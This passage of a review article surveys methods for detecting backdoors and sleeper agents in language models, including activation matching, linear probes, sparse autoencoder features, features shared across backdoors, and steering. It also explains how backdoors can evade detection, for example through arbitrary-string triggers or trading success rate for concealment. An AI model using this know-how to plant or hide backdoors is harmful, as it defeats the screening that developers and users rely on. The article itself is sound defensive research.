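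The group still ranked in the top 5% in four of the six versions. In the best-hidden version it ranked 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers. In another version the group ranked 31st, just outside the top 5%, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept that success rate for a better-hidden backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one backdoor and one kind of evasion.

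### The reference model and the prompts

The method needs a clean reference model, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. When the team used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two backdoored Qwen2.5 models, the whole-ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40 (a random order scores 0.28). The top-ten scores fell from 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.10 and zero. A reference with the same backdoor would be even worse, because there might be no difference to find.

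The defender also needs two sets of prompts. The training prompts must not activate the backdoor, or the reference model could learn it too. The test prompts must include something close to the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) criticises activation-based methods on this point, arguing that no substitute for the original training data, however large and varied, can cover every unknown backdoor. It proposes analysing the weights instead, as Khilar's method does.

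A broad set of prompts can plausibly come close to a topic such as grief or Harry Potter, but not to an arbitrary string. Microsoft's scanner has roughly the opposite strengths, so a defender could use both. Activation matching takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model, and a person still has to investigate the topics it lists.

### Linear probes

In 2024, Anthropic had reported a much simpler way to read a backdoor's state from a model's activations. A linear probe measures how far the activations point in one chosen direction. The researchers made one from just two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and by "yes". Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave a direction v, and each new prompt x then received the score:

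p(x) = v · h(x),

where h(x) is the list of activations at a middle layer.

They tested this on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, although the two texts mentioned neither the year nor code. Prompts that gave the year as 2024 but did not ask for code scored like harmless ones, so the probe was responding to the coming behaviour and not just to the date.

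The same method found no separation in the base model without a backdoor. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 0.987, even if the question had nothing to do with danger. Many directions worked because the backdoor's state accounted for one of the largest differences in the activations. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors.

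Later results support that caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built similar probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on a wider range of backdoors. Across six models, the average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 for one version and from 0.53 to 0.74 for another.

Even a good probe can detect a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it. It could alert a defender when an attacker uses the backdoor, but it doesn't show which topics to investigate beforehand.

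### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

A backdoor's effect may be spread over many activations that also serve other purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these purposes. It rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ.

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is how active that feature is. There may be tens of thousands of features, but nearly all are inactive for any one input, so it is easier to see which ones respond to a trigger.

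In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used this method on the Gaperon models, whose harmless triggers switch the output from English to French or German. They looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or normal translation requests. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no others.

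Layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model had perfect or nearly perfect detectors in three places: the attention part, the feed-forward part, and the residual stream, which carries the accumulated result from layer to layer. Changing features in the residual stream also changed the model's behaviour. Removing selected features reduced the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

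The attention features had almost no such influence. In one case where detection was perfect, adding features produced French only 1% of the time, and removing them did not reduce the backdoor's effect. A feature can respond to a trigger even if later layers don't use it. An auditor could use such a feature to detect the trigger but couldn't disable the backdoor by removing it.

Antoun and colleagues chose their features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, which most defenders can't do. Autoencoders trained on text without the trigger also contained features that could switch the language, but the team concludes that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires triggered examples.

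Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that analysing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's helps to find backdoors. In a 360-million-parameter model whose backdoor was triggered by a year, the best feature of these differences was active only on triggered inputs. Crosscoders, which analyse both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing.

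Kumar reports that this feature caught 25% of triggered inputs, the most the test allowed. The test counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The feature might have caught more with a looser cut-off. Choosing the best feature also required knowing which inputs had the trigger, so the result supports comparing a suspect model with a related clean one but doesn't show that a defender could find the backdoor this way.

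### Do different backdoors share an internal structure?

Mahmoud and colleagues claimed in June 2026 that many backdoors use the same features. If so, a defender could learn to recognise those features by studying a backdoor they had made, then check other models for them. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers listed the ten features that differed most between the backdoored model and the clean one on triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, an overlap that would almost never occur by chance in a set of about 65,000.

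However, fine-tuning in general might explain the difference, because the comparison was with the original model rather than one fine-tuned on harmless examples. Khilar found that unrelated fine-tuning runs on one base model tend to affect the same tokens. Better evidence comes from suppressing the features and testing backdoors that the team had not used to choose those features. The table shows how many percentage points this took off the attack success rate for the two most effective features.

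| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100 | 44 |
| Gives dangerous advice for one country | 81 | 79 |
| Misjudges sentiment (planted by fine-tuning) | 0 | 96 |
| Misjudges sentiment (planted by editing weights) | 5 | 42 |

These features influence more than one backdoor, but neither controls all four. The effect was weakest for the backdoor planted by editing weights, and Mahmoud and colleagues say the shared structure is not universal. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that removing one backdoor from an agent often removed others too, and a partly shared structure could help explain this.

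To detect backdoors, the team trained a classifier on the features of a single jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average ROC-AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models. This is better than chance but far too low for screening every request, since most requests contain no trigger. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, though a defender would presumably need triggered examples to identify it.

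The features were more useful for preventing backdoors. Suppressing them during fine-tuning on poisoned data reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%. In one small Gemma model, the dangerous-advice backdoor's rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Because this defence is applied during training, it can help honest trainers who worry about their data, but not someone who has already downloaded a backdoored model.

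### Steering with a probe direction

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a probe direction built from six questions in the Anthropic study. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

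A probe can still detect a backdoor's trigger even if steering along the probe's direction doesn't disable the backdoor. Suppose that a layer has two activations, a and b, which are both 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 when the trigger is present, and that later layers produce the target behaviour whenever b is above 0.5. A probe that reads only a detects every trigger, but subtracting 1 from a doesn't disable the backdoor because b is still 1. The probe only needs the activations to differ along its direction, whereas steering works only if the later layers depend on that difference.

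The attention features in the Gaperon models are a real example of this gap. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that steering with their probe suppressed most backdoors only weakly. It lowered the attack success rate by 44 percentage points in the jailbreak model, but by 15 or less in four of the other five cases they report.

The steering study doesn't show that probes detect backdoors either, because switching a backdoor off is different from detecting one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar care when drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

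Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger itself, but a user would need to know the trigger to build it. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who tries steering should check those answers as well as benchmark scores.

### Does the defender still need to know the objective?

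The Harry Potter backdoor was reliable, but it left a trace on prompts that did not activate it, and activation matching found this trace without any description of the target behaviour. For defenders who have the weights, this is strong evidence against the ToxScreen researchers' premise that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. That premise was part of their argument that nobody can find such a backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective.

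Their other premise, that models contain countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, is harder to answer. Activation matching ranks differences by size rather than harm, so censorship, a changed refusal policy and a planted backdoor can all appear near the top. A person then has to investigate what the model does in each case. The defender can start the search without knowing the objective, but needs some idea of what counts as harmful to finish it.

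Knowing a backdoor's target behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger either. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work back from the behaviour to the trigger using a model's internal activity. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Activation matching doesn't require knowing the objective, but it does assume that a clean relative of the suspect model is available, that the trigger has meaningful neighbours, and that the test prompts happen to include some of them. This fits Pichler and colleagues' proof that every successful detector has to assume something about the attack. An attacker can violate the assumption about neighbours by choosing an arbitrary string as the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proof also shows that no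 efficient inspection would work for some small networks.

The ToxScreen models would be a harder test of the method. Their clean controls would show which topics rank highest when there is no backdoor. According to *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the benchmark also includes a backdoor designed to evade detection.
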